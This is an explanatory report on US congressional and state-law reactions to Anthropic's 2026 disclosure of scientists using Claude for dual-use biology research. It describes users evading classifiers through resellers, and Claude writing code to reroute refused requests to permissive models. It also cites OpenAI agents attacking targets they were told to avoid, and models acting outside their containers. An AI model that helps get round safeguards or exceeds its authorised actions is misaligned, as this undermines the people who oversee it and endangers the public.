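# US political and regulatory reaction to Anthropic's September 2026 bioweapons disclosure

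## What Anthropic disclosed on 10 September 2026

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of general-purpose AI models. On 10 September 2026 it published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, posted the same day that Congress must ban catastrophic uses of AI such as creating biological weapons. The week before, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on "superintelligent" AI. A biodefence scholar warned against treating the five cases as proof of a secret weapons programme.

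The cases make up one section of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which is 154 pages long according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes activity that the company's threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The activity falls into seven categories: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities without permission by training another model on its answers). The team chose notable and new examples, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse. Anthropic had published similar reports in March, August and November 2025. On biology, though, it wrote that it knew of no private company that had ever published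 evidence of its own platform's possible misuse for weapons development.

### Dual-use research, uplift and classifiers

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. In biology, the two uses often start from the same laboratory work. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Both examples appear in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August post about the filters on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model on general release.

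Gain-of-function research, a narrower and more contested category, genetically alters an organism to give it a new or enhanced biological property. Virologists who do this work on dangerous viruses can learn which changes would make a natural strain more threatening, which helps health authorities recognise such a strain early. The same knowledge would also help someone trying to make the strain, and a laboratory accident could release it. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the five cases, those on chikungunya and bird flu, involved gain-of-function research.

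Uplift is the extra capability a person gets from using an AI model. Anthropic has tried to measure it in controlled trials that gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude. Anthropic used the internet as the baseline because it is the most accessible alternative to an AI model. Because the trials test only written plans, they do not show whether anyone could carry one out.

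Anthropic's main automated defence is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for prohibited subjects. When the classifier on Fable 5 flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. A broader classifier catches more dangerous requests, but also more harmless questions from doctors and students. At launch, Fable 5's classifier covered almost all biology queries. Anthropic retrained it in August, cutting biology-related hand-offs by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed largely off limits, and Anthropic advises on its help page against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

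### Older models and current ones

Anthropic says in the disclosure that its tests of two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed both were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It therefore aimed the safeguards on those models mostly at novices who might try to recreate known bioweapons. The company writes that it "cannot make that same assurance" about the models it sells now.

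Anthropic uses two thresholds to sort chemical and biological risk. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic treated the model as past CB-1, as a precaution, but short of CB-2. It had been less sure about Mythos 5, a stronger model that it does not offer to the general public. In the June system card, *Claude Fable 5*, it also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced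 actors.

Outside reviewers noted in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* that, because Anthropic already assumes several Claude models can help people with basic training, its assessment now depends on whether a model can replace experts or speed up their work. They urged the company to develop new tests of this with third parties. All five cases in the disclosure involve working scientists, the group for which Anthropic's evaluations are least conclusive.

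None of the five cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, but the orthopoxvirus case involved Opus 5, which Anthropic had released less than seven weeks before it published the disclosure. Opus 5 also receives the dual-use biology questions that Anthropic considers too risky for Fable 5.

### The five cases

Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and the research techniques. It did name the general subject of each project.

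**Case 1, chikungunya.** In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on how chikungunya spreads and escapes the immune system. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain and has no licensed treatment. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic connected the request to a reseller platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to AI models in countries the company does not serve. Anthropic does not name the Claude model involved.

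**Case 2, bird flu.** Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude to plan and analyse studies of highly pathogenic avian influenza, particularly how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs. About half of confirmed human infections with related viruses have been fatal, though these viruses do not yet spread efficiently between people. The researcher hid their location and identity, and exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Classifiers prevented the researcher from using stronger models for this work.

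**Case 3, orthopoxviruses.** A customer of another reseller used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The application came from a state-associated infectious disease laboratory and dealt with the genes that orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox and mpox, use to evade the immune system. The classifier did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

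**Case 4, venoms.** A researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to build an atlas of toxins from venomous animals, and then a computational system for optimising them. The stated goal was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. Some of the material related to paralytic toxins that are export-controlled because they could be used as incapacitating agents. The classifier rarely intervened, and Anthropic banned the account in May 2026.

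**Case 5, toxins.** A researcher on a national public research programme used Claude to redesign a range of toxins on the computer, usually stating a medical purpose. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus. When the researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude, the instructions were to keep the identity of these agents vague. Here too, the classifier mostly did not intervene before a ban in May. Anthropic does not name the model in this case or the venom case.

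Some early summaries made the research sound more sinister than Anthropic had. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote that the orthopoxvirus researcher wanted to alter the viruses to better evade immune defences. Anthropic described a project explicitly focused on weakening the viruses, and added that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or enhance the function. On bird flu, Gounder described a strain better suited to spreading between people, while Anthropic described adaptation to mammals and transmission in animal models.

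### What the word "blocked" leaves out

Much of the press coverage used the word "blocked", including Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) for the Associated Press, McPhillips' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* for CNN, and coverage by Fox Business. In the document, Anthropic usually writes "disrupted", and it explains in the section on conventional weapons that this means banning every account it could link to an actor. A ban comes after the user has received whatever help the model gave. A classifier can prevent that help, but in the five cases this fully happened only at the start of case 1.

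Anthropic banned the accounts in May, worked with partners to take down the network behind them, and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator returned within days, and its customers kept reaching Claude by other routes. The developer also used Claude to write much of the code for a mechanism that sent biology requests to other companies' more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say which competing model received the chikungunya requests, or whether it answered them. The chikungunya research progressed, and the researchers got editorial help from Claude with their results. Anthropic inferred from those materials that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It was still banning associated accounts when it published its disclosure.

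NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that Anthropic blocked "all attempts by the researchers" in this case. Anthropic did block all the original grant requests, but not every attempt in the months that followed.

Anthropic says the classifiers limited the damage in the bird flu case by confining the researcher to models that could not do expert-level biology. The researcher still received help for several weeks, which the company estimates was mainly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design.

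In the venom and toxin cases, the classifier worked as Anthropic intended. Anthropic designed it to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, and these users were experts working on novel compounds that might become medicines. Anthropic banned their accounts because the users were in regions it does not serve. A scientist doing the same work from a supported country would not have broken that rule. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably detect intent in work this technical, and that it should offer such capabilities only to users it has verified.

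### The 30-day sweep, and what Anthropic does not claim

The five cases are a selection. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company did not say how many or identify the projects. McPhillips presented all 35 or so as "potentially concerning activity", which makes the finding sound more alarming than it was. Gounder reported the figure correctly.

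Anthropic describes the people in the five cases as working scientists and says it does not assert that they meant harm. It says it withheld their names because naming them could put them at risk of harm. According to NBC News, the company said it had found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to use its technology for nefarious purposes, and had shut the accounts down out of caution. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It does claim that state actors of concern are linked to significant dual-use research, routinely get around its access controls, and often know how their work could be misused.

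John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI are in an uncomfortable position when others expect them to decide what is safe "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

### How biosecurity experts read the cases

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and disclosing the attempts. But he was worried, Gounder reported, because the company had acted voluntarily and no US government policy requires anyone to evaluate the most capable AI models for biological risks to national security.

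The disclosure also gives some grounds for suspicion about the research itself. One project was to take place at a military institute, at least two others had state funding, and the users went to some trouble to hide. Anthropic also cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the overall goal. Anthropic's argument is that a scientist may sincerely have a medical purpose while the state behind the research has another. This is a fair warning against taking stated purposes at face value, but it is not evidence against any particular scientist, because it applies equally to a laboratory with no connection to weapons.

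Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Gounder that biological research is "multi-use", with civilian, defensive and offensive applications, and that the pathogens in the disclosure are current public health threats that scientists have good reason to study. He thought the involvement of a military institute also proved little, because the US military sponsors research on infectious diseases that endanger its troops. He said nobody could tell from the disclosure whether the work was linked to a state weapons programme, and he considered it a leap to infer a secret one.

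Koblentz acknowledged that hiding from Anthropic could reflect a wish for secrecy, which can indicate a weapons programme, but said it could also reflect scientists' desire for the best available tools for their research and careers. A second expert in AI and biosecurity, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, agreed that the cases are compatible with legitimate researchers who just want the help their American and European colleagues already get.

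The cautious reading looks stronger here. Anyone in an unsupported country has to get around the regional block to use Claude, whatever they are researching, so doing it reveals little about motive. In its own sweep, Anthropic found mostly ordinary research at the institutions it worries about, which supports the same reading. The vague wording in the toxin researcher's progress reports is harder to explain this way, because hiding an agent's name does not help anyone get past a regional block. Anthropic gives no reason for the vague wording.

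To judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and independent evidence that the country has an active programme. Anthropic supplies one piece of such context, writing that in the venom case international compliance assessments had already raised concerns about that location, that class of toxins and the use of AI for bioweapons. It offers less for every other project. But it names neither the country nor the assessments, so nobody outside the company and the authorities it informed can check how strong this evidence is.

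## Casar's claim that the safeguards are voluntary, and what the law required

Greg Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, an alliance of left-leaning Democrats. In his post about the disclosure, he wrote that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". He then repeated "Voluntarily" as its own sentence, and Common Dreams quoted him calling on Congress to "BAN catastrophic AI uses like creating biological or nuclear weapons".

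On 10 August Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for logs and other details of recent security lapses, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies replied but neither released the logs, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Anthropic did not say how often in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised container, the closed computing environment meant to confine it, or whether it had told any government body. On 2 September Casar called both replies insufficient and asked for better ones by 15 September. A letter from members of Congress does not oblige a company to answer, and Democrats, as the minority in the House, could not issue a committee subpoena on their own.

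The next day, Casar and Sanders announced their bill to ban superintelligent AI. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to back up those promises. In the same release, Casar said the most advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". In an interview clip, Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he said Congress and the president had "essentially done nothing" to put guardrails on it.

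The argument behind the 10 September post is roughly as follows. AI companies' own filters and bans are what currently keep users from getting dangerous biological help. The companies chose these measures, so they can also weaken them, and the race to build stronger models gives them a reason to. A single failure could kill a great many people, and no later penalty would undo that. Congress should therefore make the safeguards compulsory.

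Casar objects in the post that companies are free not to adopt safeguards, but the ban he asked for applies to what people do with AI. A legal duty on developers to test, filter and report would address his objection more directly. Whether developers already had such duties in September 2026 depends on the specific duty and on whether one looks at federal or state law.

### Federal law

For more than 35 years, federal law had banned one of the two uses Casar named. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. The law applies whether or not the weapon maker had help from an AI model.

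The act mainly applies to weapon makers, but it also covers anyone who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to make such a weapon. An AI company could in principle commit that crime, but only if it knew what it was helping with. The act also exempts research for protective or other peaceful purposes, which is how the scientists in the five cases mostly presented their work. It does not require a company to find out what its customers are doing. A developer that knows little about its customers is probably safer under this law than one that investigates them, unless it deliberately avoids learning the facts.

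Federal law imposes almost no requirements that would answer Casar's complaint that the safeguards are voluntary. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests, including tests for biological risk. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That left no federal policy requiring anyone to evaluate these models for biological risk, a gap that worried Tom Inglesby. Gounder, who quoted him, added that no US law had required Anthropic to build the classifier or publish its findings.

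Unlike Casar's complaint, Inglesby's also covers what he calls biological AI models, which are specialised systems trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. These models can matter for work like the toxin redesign in case 5, and a rule written only for general-purpose chatbots would not cover them.

User bans are a partial exception to the lack of federal requirements. US sanctions restrict what American companies may sell to customers in a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, and could have required Anthropic to ban some users. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether they applied in this case. Anthropic cited its own regional policy for the venom and toxin bans, and that policy also excludes countries where US law would allow it to do some business.

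### What California requires

California was the first state to pass a law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, months before Anthropic found the cases it dates to May.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic is well over that threshold. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes their capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they test for them, their safeguards, their use of outside assessors, and how they respond to incidents. Whenever they release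 a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. The law accepts a system card in place of a separate report, so Anthropic can use its system cards to meet this requirement.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The ways it lists include a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a biological weapon. Providing information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

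SB 53 requires a large developer in California to have an approach to biological risk and publish it in a framework. But it does not specify which tests the company must run, what result is good enough, or what a classifier must block. No state agency approves the framework or can prevent a model's release. The law does not require developers to filter requests or ban users.

California law does oblige the company to comply with its own framework, so the safeguards are less voluntary than Casar's post suggests. If Anthropic's framework commits it to running a classifier on a model that has passed the CB-1 threshold, switching that classifier off would break the law. The Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to these duties, and a far smaller share for Anthropic.

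The company can also rewrite the framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore lawfully weaken a promise, but not in secret. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic published its account of the five cases voluntarily, but the same rule barred it from misleading readers about a catastrophic risk from its frontier models.

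The California legislature described SB 53's purpose similarly, noting in its findings that the major developers had already "voluntarily" adopted safety frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law made it compulsory to write down and follow the practices that the more careful companies had already adopted.

### Whether Anthropic had to report the five cases

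SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The term covers four kinds of event:

- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- death or injury caused by someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves;
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model;
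- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

None of the five cases appears to qualify. Anthropic reported no deaths, injuries or damage from any of them. The users got unauthorised access to Claude through resellers and disguised accounts, but they only used the service and never had the model's weights. The deception in these cases was by people, not by Claude.

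The closest any case comes is the rerouting code that Claude helped write after the bans in the chikungunya case. The developer also built a test that failed if a prohibited request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. This resembles the fourth item on the list because Claude helped a customer get around Anthropic's safeguards. According to Anthropic, however, the developer had presented the job to Claude as a way to reduce excessive refusals. On that account, Claude was misled about the purpose and did not itself deceive anyone.

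Another reason the reporting duty may not have applied to the bird flu case is that the duty covers only models above the 10^26 threshold. Haiku 4.5, one of the two models the researcher used, is small and may well fall below it. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

SB 53 has a more worrying gap in cases much worse than these. Its emergency rule requires a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the event must already be a critical safety incident, and for biological weapons that normally means the harm has begun. Read literally, the rule would not require a company to call anyone if it found a customer preparing to release a virus next week. It is hard to believe that a company would stay silent, but it would be relying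 on its own judgement, which is what Casar objects to.

Anthropic told the authorities about the chikungunya case. It is less specific about the others, saying in its introduction only that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

Even if the cases had qualified, the public would have learned less from the official reports than it did from the disclosure. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the yearly summary that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027 will be anonymised and aggregated. SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health, so an employee who thought the company was hiding a serious case could report it directly.

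### New York's RAISE Act

New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, but it had not yet taken effect in September 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's law would not have changed the answer for the five cases anyway. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text, copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. The two states' laws differ mainly in timing and enforcement.

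| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
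| Yearly summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

Hochul had signed an earlier version in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the original bill would have required annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

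The final act lets the new office write regulations, including further reporting or publication requirements, which could matter for cases like Anthropic's. The office might be able to use this power to ask for reports of serious misuse that has not yet hurt anyone, without waiting for the legislature to change the definition. It is uncertain whether a court would accept so wide a reading.

### Preemption

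Federal law could remove most of these duties by preempting, or overriding, state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Trump tried to restrain state AI regulation with an executive order in December 2025. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) identified California as the state with the most to lose, since it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016. According to IAPP, the order's two main tools are Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would need Congress or the courts to override one.

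Congress had not overridden state AI laws by September 2026, so SB 53 was still in force. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from late October, reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law and described a court fight over Colorado's AI legislation as the test case. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. On September 29, the White House and the leading companies signed an accord on the safety of frontier models, which was also voluntary.

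Anthropic sided with the states in this dispute. The American Bazaar (2026) reported in June that the company had urged Washington not to block state AI rules before federal standards existed, and that its policy framework included government authority to block dangerous deployments. Casar and Anthropic therefore agreed that voluntary measures were not enough, although they wanted very different laws.

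Both state laws already provide a way to avoid conflicting rules without Congress overriding them. Each lets the state accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. If Congress instead overrode both laws without replacing them, Casar's claim that the safeguards are voluntary would be almost entirely accurate.

### Would a duty to report have helped?

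The obvious reply to Casar is that the voluntary system worked. Anthropic found the accounts, banned them, warned other companies and told the public, all without a federal law. It also linked its own product to biological weapons at a bad time for the company, which Ortutay noted was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Zimmermann (2026), in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, highlighted Anthropic's statement that no company had published such evidence before.

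But if Anthropic really was the first to disclose such a finding, every other developer had either found nothing similar or kept it private, and the public could not know which. In the chikungunya case, for example, the public learned of the requests from the company whose model had refused them, while the company whose model was set up to receive them had no duty to say anything.

A reporting duty would help most with companies like that. Requiring every developer to report would also reduce the stigma of reporting, since a developer that publishes alone looks more dangerous than its silent competitors.

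But a law that punished late reports without requiring any monitoring could make matters worse, because it would reward the companies that know least about their users. Deadlines like California's start when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that does not look for misuse has nothing to report. Customers can also make misuse harder to detect. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with "zero data retention", meaning that the provider keeps no record of what users write. Anthropic concluded that identifying misuse in this field requires keeping at least some data.

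Deciding what to report would also be hard. Most of what Anthropic's 30-day sweep found was ordinary science. If the law required a report on anything with dual-use potential, officials would receive a lot of legitimate research and the researchers' names. American banks have a similar problem. They must report suspicious transactions, the law protects them from lawsuits when they do, and critics have long complained that they report too much to be safe.

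Compulsory reporting might also lead companies to publish less. Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably ask why it should write a public account once it had filed a confidential report to the state. The most useful parts of the disclosure, such as the admission that the classifier let most of the toxin work through, are ones a cautious company would leave out of a compulsory filing unless the law required them.

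A duty to report serious misuse to the government before anyone is hurt would probably bring in more information than it suppressed, because most companies now disclose nothing. It would need a minimum standard of monitoring and some protection for companies that report in good faith. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides this for a case like the five.

### How far "voluntarily" is accurate

Casar's description of the safeguards as voluntary is accurate for the decisions Anthropic made in these cases. No law specified how strict its classifiers had to be or required it to investigate the accounts, and no AI law required it to report what it found. The description is less accurate for the safety framework behind those decisions, because since January 2026 California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their own published rules.

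Casar's comparison with a food truck shows the difference quite well, but it should account for state AI law, since states and cities do most of the regulation of food trucks. With SB 53 in force, frontier AI is not unregulated. However, a health inspector applies standards that the truck's owner did not write and can close the truck, while California can hold Anthropic to its promises but cannot decide what those promises are.

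John Thickstun's point about the lack of democratic oversight also applies here. He described the companies' decisions as "value judgments at societal scale". When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier in August to hand off fewer biology questions, it was deciding how much risk the public should accept so that doctors and students could get better answers. That may have been a good decision, but Anthropic did not need anyone else's agreement to make it. If the change was a material modification of its framework, California law required the company to publish it and explain why.

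## What officials said, and whether the report hastened calls for regulation

Casar seems to have been nearly alone in responding to the disclosure itself. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026) carried his post the same day, but searches of news coverage found no other member of Congress, from either party, who responded publicly to the five cases that month. The others were not necessarily indifferent, since newspapers report only a small part of what members say. Anthropic had also shared findings with government authorities, so some officials may have dealt with the cases in private.

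On the afternoon of 10 September, Frank Figliuzzi (2026), a commentator and former head of counterintelligence at the FBI, posted a link to the New York Times' story about the disclosure and wrote, "Congress, hello? Anyone?"

Members of Congress had already been talking about AI for two days. Most of them were responding to a different fear, that AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone.

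### The resignation, the hacking incident and the call for a slowdown

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Press reports imply different dates for his resignation, but politicians reacted to the post, which the Axios article *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) dates to that Tuesday. Coxon had given up his equity in the company to speak out. Several people who still worked there backed him, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who wrote that human extinction could happen "in the next few years".

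Solender's article appeared early on 11 September, less than a day after the disclosure. By then dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Solender traces their calls to Coxon and his former colleagues and does not mention biological weapons. At least one call came before the disclosure. On 9 September Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, asked for a special session of Congress on AI.

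Better-known people had given similar warnings for years without this effect. In *Push for AI regulation mounts*, Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), passes on a colleague's explanation that news of "rogue AI" incidents and people's own experience of using AI agents had made the public readier to listen. The main incident was OpenAI's in July. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that carried out cyberattacks on targets their instructions had ruled out. Hugging Face was one of the victims. Kahn thinks the timing also mattered, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. He covered the disclosure in the same newsletter, but as a separate news item.

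The companies then added to the pressure. On Friday 11 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune that he favoured an industry-wide slowdown coordinated with his rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called in a blog post for a coordinated slowdown or pause among the leading laboratories in democratic countries. He said Anthropic would have independent evaluators permanently in its offices, and that some kinds of coordination between competitors would need an exemption from antitrust law. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" (Basu 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*).

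Fear of losing control of AI and fear of its misuse lead to different rules. In July, OpenAI's agents did things that people had forbidden, whereas in the five cases Claude mostly did what people asked, and the worry was who those people were and what they might do with the answers. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, used the alarm to promote his bill requiring AI developers to build in a "kill switch" that a human can activate. Such a switch might help against a swarm of agents, but it has no obvious use against a virologist who wants help with a grant application. A politician whom Coxon persuaded to act could therefore vote for a strong AI law that did very little to prevent biological misuse.

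### What Semafor reported, and what politicians gave as their reasons

*AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026), a short Semafor item of 11 September, provides the clearest evidence that the disclosure contributed to calls for regulation. Gonzalez wrote that growing fears about AI's threat to humanity had spurred such calls, though there was little consensus on how best to control the technology. He added that the disclosure, which followed a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over a feared loss of control, "has added to calls for Washington to halt" the fast progress of AI in the United States.

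That is a fairly modest claim, since Gonzalez names the general fear first and says the disclosure added to it. He says it also added to calls for a halt, which many supporters of regulation did not want. He describes the cases more starkly than Anthropic did, writing that "threat actors" had used its models to try to develop bioweapons. Anthropic did not say that the scientists meant harm, and biosecurity experts warned against assuming they did. Some of the alarm after the disclosure may therefore have come more from summaries like his than from the cases themselves.

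The reasons politicians and executives gave for their own calls are a rough check on how much the disclosure mattered.

| Date in 2026 | Who called for what | Reason given, or immediate background |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Casar and dozens of colleagues ask OpenAI and Anthropic for logs | Security lapses, including the hacking of Hugging Face |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | AI companies' failure to act on their safety promises |
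| 9 September | Luna asks for a special session of Congress | Coxon's post the day before |
| 10 September | Casar asks Congress to ban catastrophic uses of AI | The disclosure |
| About 12 September | Amodei calls for a coordinated slowdown | AI that helps to build better AI and could outrun safeguards |
| By 14 September | Rogers says development must slow | Amodei's warning |
| 15 September | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their testing bill | Swarms of AI agents hacking public websites |
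| 23 September | Ro Khanna asks for a safety agreement with China | Public concern about AI's risks |

Of the calls listed, only Casar's, on 10 September, was based on the disclosure, and he had already been campaigning for regulation for weeks. The list is a selection, and people do not always give their real reasons. A congressman who was already worried about Coxon's warning may have found it easier to believe after reading about five actual cases. The post and the disclosure came only two days apart, so nobody can confidently separate their effects.

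The disclosure was still probably a minor cause. Members were calling for action before it came out, and Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, could explain the rush of calls that week without it. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, had an obvious reason to cite the disclosure in mid-September. Their bill would create a federal programme to assess advanced AI, and their letter to congressional leaders argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". But the passages Solender quotes from the letter are about rogue agents and the damage they could do to computer systems.

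The disclosure may have influenced the content of proposals more than the number of politicians calling for them. Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill on 23 September, and it treats the ability to help design biological weapons as a warning sign of superintelligence. But they had announced the bill a week before the disclosure, so it may already have included this idea.

### A willing Congress without a plan

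In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR on 16 September that lawmakers were more willing than before to regulate AI development, but that regulation might take a while. The most immediate obstacle was a lack of time. On 11 September, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess that would last until after the midterm elections, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, planned to use some of those days for a bill on data centres.

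Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI with subpoena power. That power would have helped with one of Casar's difficulties, since OpenAI and Anthropic had declined to give him the logs he asked for. Lieu had privately suggested a similar committee in the House. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create one if his party won the majority, and some members feared it would intrude on existing committees.

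Many Democrats were already talking about 2027. Joe Morelle of New York called AI "one of our top priorities in the next Congress". Looking ahead to 2027 was realistic for a minority party, though it also gave Democrats an issue to campaign on. Some doubted the alarm. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, partly because it would spare other members' staff having to learn about AI.

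Republicans were more divided than Trump's position suggested. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax. He wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out its own rules, some of which Congress could then write into law. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrower plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them, but he doubted it would make progress. John Barrasso, his deputy, did not expect any AI bill to reach a vote in that session. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their policy lunch on 15 September included no in-depth discussion of AI regulation.

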